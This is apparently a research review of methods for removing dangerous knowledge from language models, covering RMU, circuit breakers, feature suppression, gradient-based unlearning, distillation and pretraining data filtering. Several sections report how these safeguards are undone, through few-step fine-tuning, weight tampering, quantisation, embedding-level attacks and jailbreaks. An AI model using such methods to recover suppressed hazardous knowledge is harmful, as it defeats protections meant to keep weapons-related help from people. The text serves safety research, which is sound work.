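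RMU pushes a model's activations in a random direction, unrelated to the domain. An earlier version steered them towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the gain came from making the activations larger and that a random direction worked just as well. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the displaced activations lower the model's confidence in its next tokens, so it writes wrong answers or nonsense. Linear probes on RMU-treated models did only slightly better than chance at recovering the answers. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) reports that much of the knowledge is still present, masked by the noise.

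The 2024 scores also depended on careful tuning. Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) ran RMU on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and combined forgetting and retained knowledge into one score from 0 to 1. RMU raised a Mistral model's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but barely changed those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3. Their variant of RMU, which compares the directions of activations instead of the distances between them and adjusts *α* during training, beat RMU on three of the models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1, the variant scored 0.00, which implies that the model's general knowledge had fallen to about chance level.

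### Circuit breakers

Developers can use similar training to interrupt a model while it is writing something harmful. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues replaced RMU's random target with a simpler goal, making activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss on harmful text is max(0, cos(*h*′, *h*)), so training turns the new activations away from the old ones only until they are at right angles. A retain loss like RMU's keeps other activations close to the original model's, and its weight grows during training.

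The method needs harmful text to work on, which models with refusal training seldom produce. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful requests from the training examples and kept the answers. This teaches the model to break down partway through a harmful answer if it has failed to refuse. The model also trains on ordinary refusals so that it doesn't lose them.

The share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test conditions, most of them jailbreaks. Its general test scores dropped by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and from 2.0% to 3.4% in a Mistral model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon showed that the robustness had been overstated in at least one respect, because a modified version of one attack succeeded every time. The attack alters the numbers that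 encode the prompt rather than its words. This requires access to the model's internals, so the result is more relevant to open-weight models than to those behind a company's interface.

To test how far the protection generalises, Zou and colleagues divided their training examples into six categories of harm, trained a model on each, and tested it on all six. The protection was strongest in the category the model had trained on and weaker in less similar ones, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalised less well than training on broad ones. A developer who wanted to block Rust this way would therefore need examples of most of the ways Rust comes up. In another experiment, the researchers left the activations unchanged and monitored them with a probe, replacing the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. At about the same level of over-refusal, the better of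 two probes cut Llama's average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers under the same five conditions. But the attacks in this test did not try to fool the probe. If monitoring achieves nearly as much as rewriting the representations, much of the benefit probably comes from recognising the forbidden content rather than from making the model unable to produce it.

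### Switching off features

RMU and circuit breakers move whole activations. A more selective method would find the domain's components and suppress only those. Researchers look for these components with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains, training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. The directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or natural selection. The reconstruction is never complete, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that editing features cannot change what the autoencoder leaves out.

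Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models from Google. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, so that lucky guesses would not count as knowledge. One test used a feature that was active on text about evolution and adaptation. When they set it to zero, the model still correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats more than 99% of the time, presumably because other features, or the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder missed, carried the same information. The model changed its answer only when they forced the feature to a strongly negative value, around −18 to −20. It then chose one particular wrong answer with the same confidence, so the intervention had replaced a correct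 answer with a false one rather than leaving the model ignorant.

Suppressing ten or twenty features at once made a Gemma model fail many of the biology questions. At similar levels of forgetting, it reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. To test whether the features' own directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues pushed the activation along an unrelated feature's direction whenever a biology feature became active. This worked much less well in one Gemma model, but about as well as the original method in the other. In the second model, the biology features may have served mainly to trigger a disturbance, much as in RMU.

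### Whether a domain has a region of its own

All these methods work best if a domain occupies its own region of representation space, which a developer can alter without affecting anything else. Some evidence suggests that domains are separate in this way. Probes easily distinguish medical from non-medical tokens, and RMU removed economics with little harm to econometrics. But the damage to jurisprudence suggests that other domains share much of their representation with their neighbours. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also describes knowledge as lying in overlapping subspaces, and criticises RMU for pushing on all of them in the same way.

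The region may also shift from layer to layer. Atil and colleagues trained probes for toxic language at many layers of Llama 3.1. Most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and each direction drew on many of the activation's numbers. An RMU-like loss reduced toxic output by only 2 to 3%, whereas a loss aimed at separate directions in several layers reduced it by 6 to 24%. Atil and colleagues argue that models represent toxicity, which is a manner of writing, differently from factual knowledge. The region for a factual domain may therefore shift less between layers.

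He and colleagues proved a limit that applies even when the geometry is tidy. They studied models that turn chest X-rays into lists of numbers, which hospitals may want to share so that others can detect a collapsed lung without also learning whether the patient has a chest tube. The two are correlated because doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether there is a tube, averages 0.8 in patients with a tube and 0.2 in the rest, so it reveals information about the tube. LEACE must make those averages equal. It can give every patient the same score, which destroys the diagnosis, or make the score depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which leaves the tube detectable among those patients.

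In tests on hospital X-rays and photographs of celebrities, He and colleagues found both kinds of failure, and the photographs showed larger hidden leaks where the two attributes were more closely associated. Their modified version of LEACE erases information about the tube separately within each diagnosis. This recovers most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use it to guess at the tube. The proof covers only yes-or-no labels and linear classifiers, and the experiments used only images. However, virology and immunology are similarly associated, so a developer who erases one while keeping the other should expect a similar trade-off.

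### Why losing the label differs from losing the ability

In chess, "check" is a label for a relation between pieces. LEACE could remove every linear trace of that label from a chess model's activations but leave the squares of the king and the attacking knight in place. A later layer could then work out the attack again or go straight to a reply, so the model could still respond to check without the label. The reverse is also possible, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models could recognise medical text but knew little medicine.

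*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model could still understand French, and its MMLU score held up. Testing only its written French would have wrongly suggested that it had lost the language.

RMU and circuit breakers depend on the label, because the model has to detect forbidden material before it can scramble its activations. This makes them weak when a rule learned from Rust helps find a memory error in a C++ program. The text contains no Rust, so the activations it produces may not resemble those from the forget set at all. If a developer puts C++ in the retain set to keep the model good at it, they also train the model to preserve the activations in which it applies the rule.

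## Unlearning in the weights, and how the knowledge returns

RMU and circuit breakers change a model's weights, but they mostly train it to detect a domain and stop working properly when that domain comes up. The goal of full unlearning is to remove the knowledge itself.

### A strict meaning and a loose one

Unlearning in the strict sense produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the probability distributions of the models that unlearning and retraining could produce. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical, and approximate if the distance between them is at most some tolerance *τ*. Researchers can measure that distance in the weights or in the answers to a set of prompts, but the reference is always the retrained model.

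In the loose sense, a model has unlearned something once it stops giving the right answer. In a June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues call the term "unlearning" overused and sort its loose uses by what researchers do to the model. Some researchers lower the probability of certain outputs or scramble the model's representations. Others overwrite a fact with a different one, train the model to say that it doesn't know, or leave the weights unchanged and filter inputs and outputs. These methods may be useful, but none is meant to reproduce the retrained model.

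Their main complaint is about evidence. TOFU, a popular benchmark that uses invented authors, originally compared the treated model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but several later papers dropped the comparison and counted wrong answers as success. WMDP never had a retrained model for comparison, because it measures whether a capability has fallen and doesn't define a set of documents to delete. Benchmarks that give credit for failing to answer favor the methods that most reliably suppress answers.

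Yoon and colleagues also answer some objections. Many developers only need to keep users from seeing certain content, and Yoon and colleagues accept that goal as long as it isn't called machine unlearning. Where full retraining costs too much, they suggest using a smaller retrained model or another stated substitute as the reference.

For a dangerous domain, the strict definition of unlearning is in one way too weak, because a perfectly unlearned model keeps any knowledge that the rest of its training data supports. Comparing an unlearned model with one that was never taught the domain is still useful, because it shows how a model without the knowledge behaves when someone tries to teach it.

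### Gradient ascent and the retain term

Ordinary training uses gradient descent to lower the loss −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a training text *x*. Gradient ascent on the forget set raises the loss instead, which makes that text less probable. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Many of the weights it changes also support grammar and other subjects, so the model gets worse at those too.

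Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used gradient ascent to make a model trained on BBC news articles forget some of them. The model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to keep fell from 55.2 out of 100 to zero.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler successor. Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request. NPO uses the forget text as the worse answer and supplies no better one. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is log(1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* is the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and *β* is a setting chosen in advance. The loss approaches zero as *r* does, so the training updates shrink once the text has become much less probable. That slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it, since NPO on its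 own also brought the news model's score to zero.

Developers therefore add a retain term and minimise *λL*(forget) + (1 − *λ*)*L*(retain), where *λ* sets the balance. The retain loss can be ordinary training on text the model should keep, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. With ordinary training on the retained articles, the news model scored 34.2 after gradient ascent and 38.6 after NPO. The retain term prevented the collapse, but both scores were still far below the 55.0 of a model retrained without the forget set.

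The right balance varies widely between models. In experiments on toxic language, Atil and colleagues let training choose the weight on the retain loss, which settled at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another. Developers also use very small training steps to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the step size in three common benchmarks peaks at 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3 8B's pretraining used 0.0003. The treated model's weights therefore stay very close to the originals.

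### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a treated model knows a fact again after retraining on it, the retraining may have taught it the fact afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by choosing facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They removed all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157.

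Their standard for deletion is demanding. If a method removes the year the World Health Organization was founded, the weights it produces should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have produced had the year been 1949 instead of 1948. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the treated weights and the answer should be zero.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format would not be mistaken for forgetting. The facts came from event years, MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into categories with little in common, retrained on four and tested on a fifth. In every case, the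 unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning made little difference, and retraining recovered most of the event years even when RMU was applied so heavily that the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%.

To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the model to guess, they invented people with random birth years. When a model that had never seen these people was retrained on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. They also built a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

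When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, however, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though it remained high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The low rates show that their test doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, and they cast doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. Such benchmarks may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

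The design has two weaknesses. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A skill such as programming can't be divided into independent pieces, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills.

### How little it takes

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with refusal training on the same questions. Zephyr-7B originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, each brought that below 30%, as did refusal training. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which by design leaves out the tested knowledge. The score rose to 61.6% after RMU, 52.7% after NPO and 57.0% after refusal training, so NPO was slightly harder to undo than refusal training, and RMU was easier.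 Suppressing certain directions in the activations restored the RMU model's original score without retraining.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, describe this kind of recovery as jogging a model's memory. They trained a model on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, then applied unlearning to that material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". After they retrained it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, it answered "Hermione Granger" again. Such retraining recovered missing names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

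The researchers studied the effect more closely with lists of common first names. A model memorized lists that contained the pair "Anthony Mark" a varying number of times, then unlearned them until it stopped producing the pair. They then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off after "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared. When the lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model wrote it again in every test. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less probable but left the link between them in place, so retraining the model on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

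In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods by applying them to Llama 3 8B at different strengths, which produced 65 models. They ran eleven attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives results for the best version of each of five methods. The last column gives each model's score out of ten for general conversation.

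| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

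Prompts alone recovered little, so the better methods do protect a model whose weights are kept private. They give an open-weight model little protection, because at most 16 steps of fine-tuning undid every method that left the model useful. A single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only Tamper Attack Resistance, which trains a model to withstand further fine-tuning, held up well, and its models often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests for closed models too, because fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models and so gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

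*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the newest work, examines why harmless data has this effect. Researchers had concluded from an earlier benchmark that fine-tuning revives more forgotten knowledge when the text is closer in subject to what was forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the benchmark used datasets of different sizes, so some models received more training than others. With equal training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text revived about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

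They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more and tested this with TOFU's invented authors. A model unlearned ten authors and could no longer give their full names. The researchers then retrained it either on other facts about those ten people or on questions that asked for different people's full names in the same wording. The questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, using gradient ascent, the questions restored names after a few updates, while the facts restored none. Unlearning had apparently taught the model to avoid a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of question, and training on such questions reversed this. This may also explain part of Hu and colleagues' results, since two lists of names resemble each other in both subject and form.

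Yoon, Hong and colleagues also propose rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning. This made forgetting faster, did less damage to the rest of the model and largely prevented fine-tuning on harmless data from restoring the knowledge. Fine-tuning on real text from the forgotten domain is harder to defend against.

### Recovery without any training

Quantisation is a routine way to shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. Zhang and colleagues found that it can undo unlearning. In the version they analyse, quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1), where *N* is the number of bits per weight and max|*w*| is the largest absolute weight in a group.

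Suppose the largest weight is 200. With 4 bits, the gap between allowed values is 25, so every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 8, rounding turns both values into zero and erases the change. With 8 bits, the gap is about 1.6, so 3 and 8 round to different values and the change survives.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. For methods with a retain term, the treated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After rounding to 4 bits, they had 83% of it, while rounding to 8 bits changed little. After gradient ascent, a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels scored 13.0 out of 100 for reciting them. Rounding raised its score to 75.6. A model that had never learned the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding doesn't create knowledge.

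A developer can guard against this failure by changing the weights more. Zhang and colleagues used larger steps, confined to the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. The Harry Potter model's recitation score stayed at about 16 after rounding. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one combination the larger steps cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

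### Was the knowledge hidden, or just quick to relearn?

Most of these researchers conclude that unlearning hides knowledge rather than deleting it. The main rival explanation is that unlearning does delete the knowledge, but the model relearns it quickly because of what it still knows. A programmer who knows C++ learns Rust faster than a beginner does, without ever having known Rust. On this view, a model that has lost virology but kept the rest of biology would relearn virology quickly.

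A short recovery time is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also measure how long a never-taught model takes. *Lost but not erased* (2026) made that comparison for speech models that had first learned German and then lost it while learning another language. They relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had lost English instead. The advantage vanished when researchers removed the earliest layers. The models had retained some German, but it helped only modestly, and someone who timed only those models could easily have overestimated its effect.

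The rival explanation fits the main unlearning results much less well. Deeb and Roger's facts were independent, and a model can't work out the exact year of an obscure event from general knowledge of history. Rounding the weights or rewording a prompt gives the model nothing to learn from, yet rewording was enough to recover some supposedly unlearned knowledge in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025).

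Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the same predictions. Then they retrained all three on Korean. The originally bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned it at similar speeds. A parallel experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result.

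All three models knew English and behaved alike on Korean, so related knowledge can't account for the difference. The bilingual model's weights must still have held something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. This extends the evidence for hidden knowledge from facts to skills. Together, these experiments better support the view that the common unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it, at least when the knowledge comes from pretraining. Related knowledge probably speeds up relearning too, particularly for broad skills, and its contribution may vary by domain. Most of the models in these studies had 8 billion weights or fewer, and the relative contributions of hidden and related knowledge may differ in larger ones.

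### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' experiment also suggests a way to make unlearned knowledge harder to recover. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. If the student starts from random weights and sees only the teacher's outputs, it can't pick up hidden knowledge that doesn't affect those outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearning to suppress a domain in one model, then distilled that model into a new one of the same size. The new models were much slower to relearn the domain, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen it.

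The student learns whatever the teacher still shows, so the first step has to work well. One teacher, trained to make its predictions on forget text as close to random as possible, solved 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems. An RMU teacher solved 6.8% and 62%, and its student was easier to retrain.

Training a new model from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, is a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*, where *θ* denotes the unlearned weights, *N* is random noise and *β* sets the strength of the noise. At *α* = 0 nothing changes. As *α* rises towards 1, less of the old model survives, so the removed knowledge is harder to retrain and the model takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted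 retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that training from scratch needs, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which helps when nobody can sort the whole dataset by subject.

These figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to WMDP with Google's Gemma 2 2B, it again slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. They attribute this to the short repair phase, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A large developer could use much more, and may plan to distil its model anyway, in which case unlearning beforehand adds little cost. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on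 a frontier model.

### Keeping one domain and dropping the rest

All the methods so far need examples of what to forget, and nobody can list every dangerous request. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), the developer instead specifies one domain to keep, such as medicine, and the model unlearns everything else. This suits a system built for a single job.

The forget set is text the model writes itself, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Training lowers the average log *p*(*x*) over this text, which pushes the model towards giving every possible token the same probability. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning on medical instructions preserves the permitted domain. When a request produces nearly uniform predictions, the system replaces the resulting gibberish with a fixed refusal.

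This treatment reduced medical performance only slightly. OLMo 2 7B, the largest model Sasaki and colleagues tried, averaged 50.6% on four medical tests before the treatment and 47.5% after it. On one test set, the success rate of jailbroken harmful requests fell from 29.2% to 0.3%, compared with 42.1% after ordinary unlearning with 40,000 harmful examples and the same medical training. Their explanation is that a jailbreak's wording makes a harmful request look more like an everyday one inside the model, and exclusive unlearning covers everyday requests while ordinary unlearning doesn't.

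Outside medicine the losses were severe. Results for the same model on general tests were:

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| General exam (MMLU) | 44.2% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 59.6% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 76.3% | 47.9% | 25% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 77.3% | 64.2% | 50% |

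The science questions the model could still answer were often about biology or health, so a developer who keeps medicine will probably also keep some knowledge of related subjects.

Like the older methods, exclusive unlearning can be undone by fine-tuning. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their treated models on 400 ordinary instructions, and the success rate of harmful requests rose to about 40%. They conclude that the harmful abilities were still in the weights and recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which excludes open-weight release.

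Distilling the treated model into a fresh one might help, because the treated model's predictions outside medicine are close to random and would pass on very little. But the fresh model would have to learn ordinary language from a model that has largely stopped producing it outside medicine. When Sasaki and colleagues trained randomly initialised models only on data from the retained domain, the models never learned to write properly and scored almost zero.

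## Withholding the domain's training data

A model that has never read about a domain has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to uncover. Data filtering relies on this. The developer removes the domain's text from the pretraining data and trains a model on the rest.

Withholding a domain's training data is expensive to test, because each experiment needs at least two models trained from scratch, one with the domain's text and one without. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI blamed this cost for the shortage of public research. She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford the work but keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained exactly what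 it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

### Choosing what to remove

Suppose a developer wants to train a model without any documents about the programming language Rust. The pretraining data may contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer first checks them against a list of keywords, which takes very little compute. "Borrow checker" occurs almost only in writing about Rust, but "cargo", the name of Rust's package manager, also occurs in writing about ships. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms go into the training data. A classifier scores the rest from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the document is more likely to be about Rust. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

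The threshold determines which kind of mistake the filter makes more often. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents about Rust, and the filter discards 1,500 documents, 950 of them about Rust. Its recall, the share of Rust documents it caught, is 95%. Its precision, the share of discarded documents that were about Rust, is 63%. The model can still learn from the 50 Rust documents the filter missed, and it loses 550 harmless ones, many of them probably about C++ or other languages close to Rust. With a lower threshold, the filter would miss fewer Rust documents but discard more harmless ones.

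*Deep Ignorance* describes a filter of this kind for biology related to weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP benchmark's collection, and further checks cut these down to 6,178. The list still included terms as broad as "bioinformatics", the general name for computing in biology. In tests, the keyword screen caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, so the screen's precision must be far lower on ordinary web pages, where relevant documents are rarer.

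The classifier keeps some of the harmless documents that the keyword screen flags. The team trained it on about 198,000 documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams so that it would recognise the subject in other forms. In the last phase of pretraining, which uses a smaller collection with more science in it, the keyword screen flagged 936 of every 10,000 documents. The filter discarded 496 of those with the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, and 202 with it at 0.5. The lower threshold can discard even a document that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless. Building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

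A classifier that does well in tests may still fail as a filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94.

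Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small classifier. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better on its own. They suspect this was because real documents differ from the ones Claude had written, and because harm is hard to define in a prompt.

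### What filtered models lose

*Deep Ignorance* trained one of its 6.9-billion-weight models on unfiltered data and others on data filtered with different versions of its filter. The version that used the classifier replaced the documents it removed with ones that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still contained about as much science. The table compares two filtered models with an unfiltered one.

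| Filter | Biology, choosing among four answers | Biology, each answer scored separately | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Keywords only | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the last phase | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |

Guessing earns 25% on both biology tests. In the first, the model sees all four answers and picks one. In the second, it rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't compare them. Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing in the first test and nearly all of it in the second. Some of the margin that remains in the first may come from multiple-choice shortcuts, since the team probably missed a few when it removed the questions open to them. (On WMDP's original biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.)

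They also tried teaching filtered models false biology. They had Claude rewrite papers on the withheld subjects so that the content was wrong, then mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology's vocabulary to guess better.

Anthropic's filter had a much smaller effect. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a medium-sized model's score on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, harmless biology and chemistry, code and prose didn't drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisier. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so its score had little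 room to fall. The filter also had a narrower target, information about weapons, while the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* covered much of the surrounding biology.

OpenAI's experience was even less encouraging. According to *gpt-oss*, the report released with OpenAI's open-weight models of that name, the company filtered harmful text from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets.

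To test whether the filtering had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model that does about equally well on general tests but didn't have its biology data filtered in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They expected it to do better at biology, but it didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also saw a possible advantage in this, since someone who trained gpt-oss on more biology might not gain much from it quickly either.

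This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Half of a large biology collection is still large, and the second half of the documents on a subject probably teaches a model much less than the first. The two models also differed in other ways, whereas the other experiments compared models that differed only in the filter. If o4-mini's data had already gone through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison measured only the effect of the halving. The comparison does suggest that developers should expect little benefit from removing only some of the documents on a subject.

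### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that discards whole documents wastes harmless text because few documents keep to one subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about growing vegetables without soil that mentions food poisoning in passing. In their educational web text, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so filtering by document removed as much harmless text as medical text. It also missed short medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else.

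They tried filtering by token instead, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a blank marker. To get labels, they used a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models, picking out about 600 features that responded to medical text and marking the tokens that activated them. They then trained a small classifier on those labels, because running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

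For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering. It also had a far larger effect on the biggest models, which explains the gap between the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns mentioned earlier. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model in subjects outside biology and medicine. A grader gave the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's score for correctness. For example, one model's answer about how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as a lack of heat.

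A developer may also want the model to refuse questions on the missing subject instead of making up answers. Earlier research suggested this could be difficult, because models with less exposure to toxic text were sometimes worse at recognising it and harder to train against producing it. But when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

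They explain this, like their probe results, by the model's ability to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. Toxic text consists of ordinary words, so a model can't recognise it that way. *Deep Ignorance* draws a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. A model needs precise facts to help with virology, and those come from a small share of its training data, but it can be rude without any special knowledge. The paper suggests that filtering may give lasting protection only where the model would need such facts.

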